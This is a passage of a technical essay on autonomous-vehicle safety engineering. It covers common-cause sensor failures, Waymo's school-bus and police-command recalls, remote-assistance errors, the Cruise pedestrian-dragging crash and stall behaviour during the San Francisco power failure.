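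But manufacturers design these systems for cars with a driver, who is supposed to brake first. The systems tend to brake late so that they don't startle the driver with false alarms. If such a system starts braking at 7 m/s² when the car is one second from impact at its current speed, it slows the car from 35 mph to about 11 mph, or from 45 mph to about 25 mph, before the car hits. That could save a pedestrian's life, but the car doesn't stop in time. Perception Simplex brakes as soon as it finds a missed obstacle that the car could hit, which is early enough to avoid contact if the car is within the system's speed limit.

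The system may also perform worse at night. In an interview published as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025), Shimon Solodkin, Mobileye's product director for emergency braking, called the legal maximum for low-beam headlamps a key benchmark for how well the system works in the dark. A camera-based backup would therefore be weakest in the same conditions as a camera-based main system.

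When the two systems give conflicting commands, the backstop's brake command has to override the main system's accelerator command. The backstop should also have its own sensor and power supply, or a single broken part could disable both systems. There is little public evidence on emergency braking in this role, and most of it comes from the reconstructions of the Tempe crash.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

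Suppose two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Mobileye uses this multiplication to describe its separate camera and lidar/radar subsystems.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as thick fog, that makes both channels miss. If $p$ is the miss rate of each channel and $\beta$ the share of misses with a common cause, the joint rate is

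$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000509.$$

That is about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the rate for independent channels.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 201 times |

At 5%, common causes account for 98% of the joint misses, so eliminating every independent miss in both channels would lower the joint rate by only about 2%. Engineers would do better to find what causes the shared misses and choose a second channel without that weakness.

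Shared misses are also hard to find by testing. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a developer would need about 60,000 pedestrian encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A quicker method is to collect the encounters that one channel missed and check whether the other missed them too. If the channels fail independently, the second would miss about 1 in 1,000 of these, but if 5% of misses have a common cause, it would miss about 1 in 20. A few hundred recorded misses would be enough to show the difference.

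### Evidence on how often sensors fail together

Public measurements of how often cameras, lidar and radar miss the same object are hard to find. Developers generally begin by assuming that different types of sensor fail independently.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a worked example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, BMW would need about 100,000 stops without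 a failure, so assuming independence reduces the data required by a factor of 100.

The researchers assume independence for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later step for dependent performance. The example's result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose heavy spray makes two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The vote would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, but a sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of containing no shared miss.

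Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on an assumption they call approximate independence. They want safety-critical sensing mistakes to occur less than once in a billion hours, and calculate that checking this directly would take a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. The difficulty of checking directly makes the assumption attractive, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

The physics of the sensors suggests that the share of misses with a common cause changes with the place and the weather, so a single figure measured on clear days would be misleading. Darkness impairs cameras but not lidar or radar, which send out their own signals, so pairing a camera with either should help a lot at night. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar but affects radar less. A child hidden behind a parked van is invisible to both camera and lidar, and another sensor on the same roof would not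 help detect her. Channels can also fail together because they share a wrong map, a power supply or mislabelled training images.

A third channel can help when two fail together. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several designs with injected faults, some of which affected two channels at once. Adding a third channel clearly improved the vehicle's ability to keep driving, even though that channel had its own limitations. A comparison system based on RSS could not keep driving in any test where an object remained in front of the vehicle, and it had to brake at 8 m/s² when it intervened. The three-channel version had to brake that hard in only one test scenario, at speeds above 10 m/s.

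## Deciding when a stopped vehicle may move again

A vehicle that has stopped correctly must still decide when to move again, and moving too early can be as dangerous as not stopping. Waymo vehicles have moved too early because a prediction overrode the stopping rule, because a remote worker gave a wrong answer, and because passing traffic hid the police officer who had stopped the car.

### Waymo's school bus recall

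Waymo designs its vehicles to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is useful when a city bus wants to pull out from a stop. But in recall report 25E084, which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, the company describes how the feature led its cars to drive past school buses that were still signalling:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
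2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. The ADS concluded from this that it might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moved off to get out of the way, although the bus's signals were still active.

The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. The software had presumably already ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped, but this did no harm while it rarely classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. Tests of the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem, since the new predictions may have been better on average. To catch it, engineers would have had to replay school bus stops through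 the whole system.

A car that waits for a school bus with its stop arm out does not delay the bus, because the bus is letting children on or off. An ambulance behind the car is a harder case, because it may need the car to move. Even then, the Texas statute does not list blocking another vehicle among the events that end the duty to stay stopped.

The first event Waymo traced to this behaviour was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on before the stop arm had folded. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the mechanism. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a correction before the next regular update, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

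With the remedy, keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for an active school bus. This is a better correction than improving the forecasts alone, because a wrong forecast can no longer make the car move too early through this feature. The car can still do so for other reasons, and the Austin school district recorded more violations after the update.

Waymo accepts in the report that driving past the bus may raise the risk of a collision, but adds that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional. Those sensors would help with a child in plain view, but a child may also step out from in front of the bus, where they can't detect her until late. A car that passes too close may then have no safe speed, as the earlier calculation for hidden areas showed.

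### The Atlanta incident

The best-known case happened in Atlanta, also on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety operator approached the right side of a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and its crossing control arm extended. This last arm is a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children from walking close to the bus, where the driver can't see them.

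The Waymo stopped at first, then steered briefly to the right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove away down the bus's left side. On the way it passed the crossing arm, near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

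The mechanism in the recall could explain what the car did, since a car waiting close to the front of a bus might well seem to be in the bus's way. However, Waymo did not expressly attribute the Atlanta incident to that mechanism. The first known event in the recall report has the same date as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo found that event through its own monitoring and said the car slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA said the car in Atlanta stopped. The two accounts may describe the same event or separate ones.

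Other incidents may have had different causes. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and the August software can't have caused any that came before it. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes a letter in which a lawyer for Austin's school district described a Waymo that passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. That car may have moved because the space in front of it was clear. If so, it confused two reasons to stop, because the bus's signals still required it to wait after the student had left its path.

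### The wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an Austin school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo was coming the other way. The street has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane but no divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence, based on video:

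1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

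Nobody was hurt. The weather was clear and the road was dry, so bad weather doesn't explain the agent's answer. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or how long the agent took to reply. The agent may have had a small or unclear picture of the bus, or may have looked at it between flashes of its lights.

The question's wording may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that either answer was no. An agent who can't see the lights needs a third option, "I can't tell", and the published account doesn't indicate whether there was one.

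Six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the ADS or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked how Waymo designs and changes the interface its agents use.

The NTSB has published only preliminary findings on the Austin incidents and has not determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear until early 2027.

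### Whether advice should cancel a hard constraint

The agent in Novi replied that this was not a school bus with active signals, but did not tell the car to ignore the school bus rule. If the software accepted the reply, the rule no longer applied and the car could pass the bus without violating any constraint in its planner. A ban on overriding hard constraints would not have prevented this unless it also limited which facts an agent can change.

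There are good reasons to let agents correct the car. They can release it when a reflection on a parked bus's lamps has kept it stopped, or recognise that a bus has broken down and is waiting for a mechanic.

But agents make mistakes too, and a single answer is weaker evidence than it may seem. Let $p$ be the probability that the signals are active, as judged before the agent answers, and let $e$ be the probability that the agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

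$$\frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}.$$

Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time. An agent's "No" then lowers the probability that the signals are active to 15.5% if the car was 90% sure they were, and to 2% if it was 50% sure. Both are above the 1% stopping threshold from the earlier example, so the car should stay where it is.

A "No" from a second agent would reduce the probability in the 90% case to 0.4%. This meets the 1% threshold but not the 0.1% threshold suggested for schools. The calculation assumes that the two agents err independently, which is doubtful if both look at the same blurred picture.

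A sensible policy would let agents' advice fill gaps in what the car can see but not overrule what it sees clearly. If a van blocks the car's view of the lights, an agent with another camera angle could report their state. If the car's cameras show an extended stop arm, an agent's "No" should prompt a second check. Agents should still be allowed to add a stop at any time, because a mistaken stop is usually much less dangerous than a mistaken release. This policy would have kept the car in Austin waiting only if its perception system had detected the signals with reasonable confidence, and the published record doesn't establish whether it did.

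### The police officer whom traffic hid

Waymo filed recall 26E087 on 19 November 2026 after a crash on 8 May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarises the filing, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop and it stopped completely at the stop line. Crossing traffic then temporarily hid the officer. The car entered the junction when it seemed clear and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

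A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same collision. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) gives the month as May but omits the day, though the officers directing traffic and the order of events match. It places the crash in Austin at 10:01 a.m. The Waymo stopped, then moved off after the cross traffic cleared. One of the officers had directed another car into the junction. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the other car's front left side struck its front right. The Waymo's recorded speed was 8 mph. No one in either car reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed.

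At 8 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in about 2.7 metres. The Waymo still could not avoid the collision, so it probably detected the other car very late. Braking for visible traffic was therefore a poor substitute for waiting. An empty junction was also no evidence that the car could go, because the officers were deciding who would enter it next.

AutoSpies infers that the car "apparently forgot" the officer's command once it lost sight of the officer. That is the simplest explanation, but the software may instead have stored the command and then allowed a clear junction or a timer to cancel it. The Straits Times reports only that the fix should help the vehicles respond better to manual commands, which fits either explanation.

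This recall, like the closed-lane one, appears to cover the entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo began sending the update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

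### Storing the stop until its reason ends

Engineers can guard against these failures by having the software store the stop. Once the car has a reason to stop, it goes into a hold and stays there until it has positive evidence that the reason has ended. In symbols,

$$H_t = S_t \lor (H_{t-1} \land \neg E_t).$$

Here $H_t$ means that the car is on hold at time $t$, $S_t$ that it detects a reason to stop then, and $E_t$ that it has evidence that the earlier reason has ended. If the car detects neither the flashing lights nor evidence that they have stopped flashing, $S_t$ and $E_t$ are both false and the hold continues.

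The logical rule for school buses given earlier releases the car when the red lights are not on. If engineers program this as "the camera detects no red lights", the rule will also release the car when a truck drives between it and the bus and blocks the camera's view. The perception system therefore needs to report each signal as active, inactive or unknown.

Lidar can help distinguish "inactive" from "unknown". If the bus's lights are 30 metres away but a laser pulse sent towards them returns from a surface at 12 metres, something is in the way. The software should then report "unknown", even though the camera shows no red light.

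Designers then have to list, for each reason to stop, what can end the hold.

| Reason for the hold | Evidence that ends it | What must not end it |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | A clear view of dark lights and a folded stop arm, or the bus driving away | A blocked view, other cars passing, or a forecast that the bus wants to move |
| Red light | A green light for the car's own lane | A dim or hidden light, or traffic moving in the next lane |
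| Police officer's command | A signal to go that is meant for this car | Losing sight of the officer, or an empty junction |
| Person in the path | The person seen outside the path and not heading back | Losing track of the person |

In the school bus row, either flashing lights or an extended arm should start a hold, but the lights must stop flashing and the arm must retract before the car leaves. This fits NHTSA's information request, which covers cars that pass while a bus is finishing its stop or while its arm is out for any reason.

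The second column has to be a complete list, so that neither a growing delay penalty, like the one in the invented planner earlier, nor a prediction that the car is blocking someone can end the hold. The third column lists cases for designers to test. In Austin on 12 January, for example, five other vehicles drove past the bus, so a car that copied other drivers would have left too.

The hold should begin when the duty to stop begins, because a hold that began only at a standstill would not have applied to the car that slowed to 5 mph on 22 September. It should also stay attached to the bus and its location, even if the tracking software loses the bus and then reports it as a new object. A hold tied to a tracking number could disappear, as the pedestrian's tracking history did in Tempe.

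A hold can't help if the perception system never recognises the reason to stop. After a false detection, it also keeps the car waiting until the software establishes that nothing is there.

### Requiring ten "inactive" readings

Even with a clear view, the software will sometimes misread a signal, so it should not release the car on one reading. Suppose it checks the bus's lights ten times a second and ends the hold after ten consecutive "inactive" readings. If each reading of an active signal has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that ten in a row are wrong is

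$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. A 30-second stop contains 291 overlapping runs of ten readings, and the chance of a false release at any point during the stop is still less than 1 in 30 billion.

Suppose a truck hides the lights throughout the stop and the software reports "inactive" whenever it detects no light. Every reading is then wrong for the same reason, and the car moves off after one second. Requiring 100 readings would only delay the mistake to ten seconds. If the software reported "unknown" instead, the count would never begin.

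Glare falls between these two cases. It might still cause errors in only 5% of readings overall, but each wrong reading would have a 90% chance of being followed by another.

| Readings of an active signal | Chance of a false release in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, 5% of readings | Less than 1 in 30 billion |
| Errors that persist, also 5% of readings | About 45% |
| Signal hidden and reported as "inactive" | Certain, after 1 second |

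The first two rows have the same average error rate. As with missed pedestrians, developers therefore need to measure how long errors last, especially in low sun, rain and partly blocked views.

A working flashing light is dark for part of each cycle. If it is dark for half a second at a time, the camera will correctly record five dark frames in a row, and a rule that required only five would release the car between flashes. The required run of dark frames therefore has to be longer than the longest dark gap. The flash pattern can also vary from bus to bus. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin school district after the 2025 incidents to review data on different light patterns and conditions.

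The ten-reading rule also delays the car when it is allowed to move. If readings are right 95% of the time, the car takes an average of 1.3 seconds after the lights go off to get ten correct readings in a row. At 80% this takes 4.2 seconds, and at 60% it takes 41 seconds, again assuming independent errors. With poor readings, the car could therefore hold up traffic long after the bus has finished.

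### Preventing the hold from stranding the vehicle

The main objection to a stored stop is that the car may never get the evidence it needs to end it. Lung and Carlson report that when a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic. A stored stop that only a green light could end would make such blockages worse.

Stranded cars can also endanger people. During the response to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, and a police officer had to get in and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stopped on US Route 101. Four vehicles passed it safely in just over two minutes, but then an SUV tried to pass and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck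 went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

These cases are a good reason to give the car other ways out of a hold, but they don't justify letting it guess that the hold is over. **A time limit** can trigger the next attempt to resolve the situation without ending the hold itself. With invented times, it might work like this:

| Time without a clear view of the signal | What happens |
|---|---|
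| 5 seconds | The car looks for a better view from a permitted position |
| 15 seconds | It asks a remote agent for information |
| 45 seconds | A second agent checks, and the planner looks for a way to leave without passing the signal |
| 2 minutes | The operator sends staff or contacts the police |

The timer runs only while the signal's state is unknown. If the car can see the red lights flashing, it waits as long as they flash.

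**Repositioning** can be enough when a parked van or a queue of traffic hides the signal. A car moving at 1 m/s, with a half-second response and gentle braking of 4 m/s², can stop in about 0.6 metres, so it can edge forward safely if it has room. Before the car moves, the planner has to set how far it may go. A car that an officer has stopped at the line has no room to move. A car waiting 20 metres from a school bus may have several metres, but using them requires the looser version of the rule, which allows creeping.

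Creeping can also go wrong. The Dallas Express' *Waymo self driving car red light violation caught on camera in Dallas* quotes a witness who said a Waymo "kept creeping up in the intersection" and then ran the light. Waymo said the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the car's lane. If moving still doesn't give the car a clear reading, it should stay behind its limit and try something else.

The Dallas case also complicates how a car should handle power failures. If designers let the car treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, as many US states require human drivers to do, it could mistake a red light that looks dim from one lane for a dead one. Before treating a light as dead, the car should check the other lights at the junction, and the operator can check whether other cars nearby also report it as dead.

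Advice from a human agent is the most flexible way to release a stopped vehicle, provided the software checks it. The agent should answer separate questions, such as "Is the stop arm folded?" and "Are the red lights off?", and be able to reply "I can't tell". The software should compare the answers with the latest sensor readings and keep the vehicle stopped if they conflict. It also needs to check again just before the vehicle moves, because the lights may have come on since the agent looked.

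Remote advice may be too slow when an ambulance is waiting, so emergency workers need a quick way to take manual control, as the officer in Austin did. The stored hold must not prevent them from moving the car.

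## Choosing a response when stopping is itself dangerous

Staying stopped is safe only if the vehicle is in a safe place. Otherwise it may have to move, even after a fault or a crash, but moving can also make things worse. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

### The minimal risk condition

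An ADS that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition. Despite its name, this need not be the safest outcome available. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the SAE taxonomy requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked across a fire station's exit could meet that definition. Designers therefore have to decide which kind of stop suits each situation, and whether the car should first drive somewhere better.

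| Response | Conditions that favour it | What the car must perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Slow street, severe fault, or possible contact with a person | The lane ahead, for the length of the stop |
| Pull over | Fast or busy road, with most sensors still working | The road edge, free space beside it, and anyone approaching from behind |
| Leave the junction first | The car is already inside a junction or on a crossing | Crossing traffic, pedestrians, and room beyond the exit |
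| Continue slowly | Partial fault and nowhere safe to stop nearby | Everything that normal driving needs, at shorter range |

Stopping in lane requires the least perception, because the car is already monitoring the road ahead. If the car instead slows to 10 mph and takes 3.5 seconds to move one lane's width towards the kerb, a cyclist riding along the kerb at 15 mph gains nearly 8 metres on it, so the car needs a clear view at least that far behind. It may no longer have that view if the fault that ended the trip was a failed side camera.

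Stopping in lane shifts some of the danger to the people behind. A following driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, but 104 metres from 65 mph.

Cruise dealt with this tradeoff by defining five "degraded states", which it included in a public filing about the October crash (Cruise, 2024). In the first two, the car keeps driving, with tighter limits in the second if necessary. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, it has lost part of its main driving function, so it slows gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections. In the fifth, it has lost that function entirely and stops quickly in its lane.

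The manoeuvres become simpler as the car loses capability. But the scheme works only if the car detects its own fault, and the Cruise car was not in a degraded state just before the October crash.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the lane of a self-driving Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what followed.

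| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, travelling at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
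| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel rotations puts it in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

During the pull-over, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The car had detected the collision, and its software used the object tracks from the moment before to work out where on the car the impact had occurred. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

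Cruise's collision software chose its response partly from the type of object and the location of the impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The side impact led to a less severe response, a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another.

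The perception system had also failed to classify the woman consistently, but this did not affect the car's choice of response, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Cruise's design therefore allowed the car to move after a side impact with someone who might be a pedestrian. In this case, the design allowed an error about location to cause a further serious injury.

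Sources disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have avoided contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Koopman takes this as evidence that the car responded too slowly, and adds that it sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane earlier. Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. Exponent's conclusion that a typical human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, though its researchers say an attentive driver would not have driven on afterward without investigating.

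Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of its driverless software. It defines the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said its updated collision software would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October collision, but did not say the car would now stay still after every contact with a possible person.

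Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If the true interval were 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 39%; if it were 100 million miles, the chance would be 5%. One crash is weak evidence, but it fits the shorter interval better. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in 2025, and at that rate a collision this rare would recur every 5 to 50 weeks.

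California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, saying the company had not told it about the pull-over. The law firm Cruise hired to investigate found poor leadership but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise later stopped operating robotaxis.

### Staying still after any contact

If Cruise had instead required the car to stop after any contact and stay where it was, the car would only have needed to detect that it had touched something, which it did on 2 October. It would not have needed to identify what it had hit, or determine where the impact was or whether its map showed the lane edge correctly.

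The rule is harder to apply when the contact is light. A car moving at walking pace that brushes against someone may record a smaller jolt than one that hits a pothole. Designers who want to cover such cases have to accept some needless stops or add sensors that detect touch.

The rule also needs to specify when the car may move again, and that decision requires more information than the decision to stop. The car has to establish that nobody is underneath it or against its side, where its own body blocks much of the sensors' view. After the October crash, a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them.

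Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed remote assistance's approval before moving again. Remote staff had live video and audio within 5 seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The outside investigators could not interview that person, but if the notes are accurate, even a short wait might have been enough. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also recommends waiting for remote confirmation, and lists a safety driver in the car as another way Cruise could have avoided the dragging.

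The main argument against the rule is that staying still can injure people. After a light collision with another car on a motorway, both vehicles should usually move to the shoulder. A reasonable version of the rule would let the car pull over only if it had clearly identified the other object as a vehicle and detected no sign of a person nearby. If it was unsure what it had hit, it would stay where it was.

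### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stayed stopped for too long after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

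The company paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. The pause came too late to keep the cars out of the fire service's way. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

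The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports much worse disruption than the company does. It counts more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and at least 63 that someone had to retrieve manually. At least three hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

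The figure of 1,500 may count stoppages rather than separate cars. Waymo had just over 2,500 vehicles across five metropolitan areas, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so 1,500 cars would be more than half its fleet. In a filing on behalf of the emergency services, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, refers to "stoppage event data" from Waymo and acknowledges that the city's own records can't show the full effect on emergency response.

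Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its first-responder hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo later told the city that about 70 people at a time assist its whole fleet. A team that size can quickly fall behind. Suppose 20 of them are free to help San Francisco and each request takes 2 minutes, so they can answer 10 a minute. If 12 requests arrive each minute, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 12 minutes. If only 8 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. Requests usually come from unrelated problems, but a blackout makes many cars send the same request at once.

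CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base. Waymo's own account mentions only the backlog. Both may have contributed, but more staff would not have helped cars that had lost their connection. A car in that situation must be able to choose a safe place to wait without a reply from base.

Waymo said it was giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, because a report of a power failure is independent evidence that a light that looks dark has lost power. But lights at the edge of the affected area may still work, and power can return while a car waits, so the car still needs to check the signal just before it moves. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

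In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the backlog and the unanswered calls, but blocking a lane while waiting for an answer was part of the vehicles' design. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking one another. Staff who help each car separately may then release one that has nowhere to go, so the operator needs to plan which car should leave first.

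The city's complaints continued after the December changes. After gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on 4 July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide rules on how autonomous vehicles should operate during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Needless braking and rear-end collisions

Braking hard unnecessarily is dangerous even if the car drives on a moment later. Suppose a human driver follows a self-driving car one second behind at 35 mph, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². The cars don't collide if the self-driving car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², but if it brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind hits it at about 23 mph.

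The best public figures come from an investigation of Cruise that NHTSA (2022) opened because hard braking and immobilisation both turned the cars into unexpected obstacles. When it closed the case in August 2024, NHTSA had data on 7,632 hard-braking events. It found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, or about one for every 760 hard-braking events. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

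This is not the crash rate for needless braking, because NHTSA selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was justified. NHTSA also did not give the number of miles driven. If all the events fell within the roughly five million miles that Cruise had driven by October 2023, the cars braked hard about once every 650 miles and contributed to one of these crashes every 500,000 miles. These rates are rough because the events and the mileage may cover different periods.

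When the investigation opened, a Cruise spokesman said that in each of the first three crashes the car had been responding to another road user's aggressive or erratic behaviour, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM’s Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues*. In August 2024, however, the company recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). The cars could brake unexpectedly because they mispredicted a close follower's path, measured a close follower less precisely, or responded wrongly to something ahead. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the defect, Cruise said this braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. The company gave NHTSA data showing fewer hard-braking incidents after the software update.

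Braking gently on weak evidence lowers this risk, but a backup such as Perception Simplex can only brake to a full stop.

NHTSA found no crashes or injuries among the immobilisation incidents it reviewed, and said the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped. A crash count would not include the kind of harm San Francisco reported, such as a delayed ambulance.

### Four situations

The table applies these considerations to four cases. The numbers in the workings below it are illustrative.

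| Situation | First response | What the car must establish | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signal | Stop at the line, then cross as at an all-way stop | The signal is dead, it is the car's turn, and there is room beyond the junction | Turn off or park before the junction |
| Possible contact with a person | Stop in lane and stay still | Before moving, that nobody is under or against the car | Wait for someone to check at the scene |
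| Loss of a main sensor on a fast road | Slow down, then pull onto the shoulder or take an exit | How far the remaining sensors can see, and that the space beside the car is clear | Stop in lane with hazard lights on |
| A stop that would leave the car on rail tracks | Wait before the tracks, or drive clear if already on them | There is room for the whole car beyond the tracks | Stay back, or reverse off if the way behind is clear |

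When the traffic lights at a 20-metre junction have failed, a 5-metre self-driving car accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s² takes 5 seconds to clear it. Another car travelling at 25 mph covers 56 metres in that time. Some drivers won't stop at a dead light, so the self-driving car needs a clear view of at least 56 metres along the side road. If a van blocks the view, the self-driving car can edge forward or choose another route.

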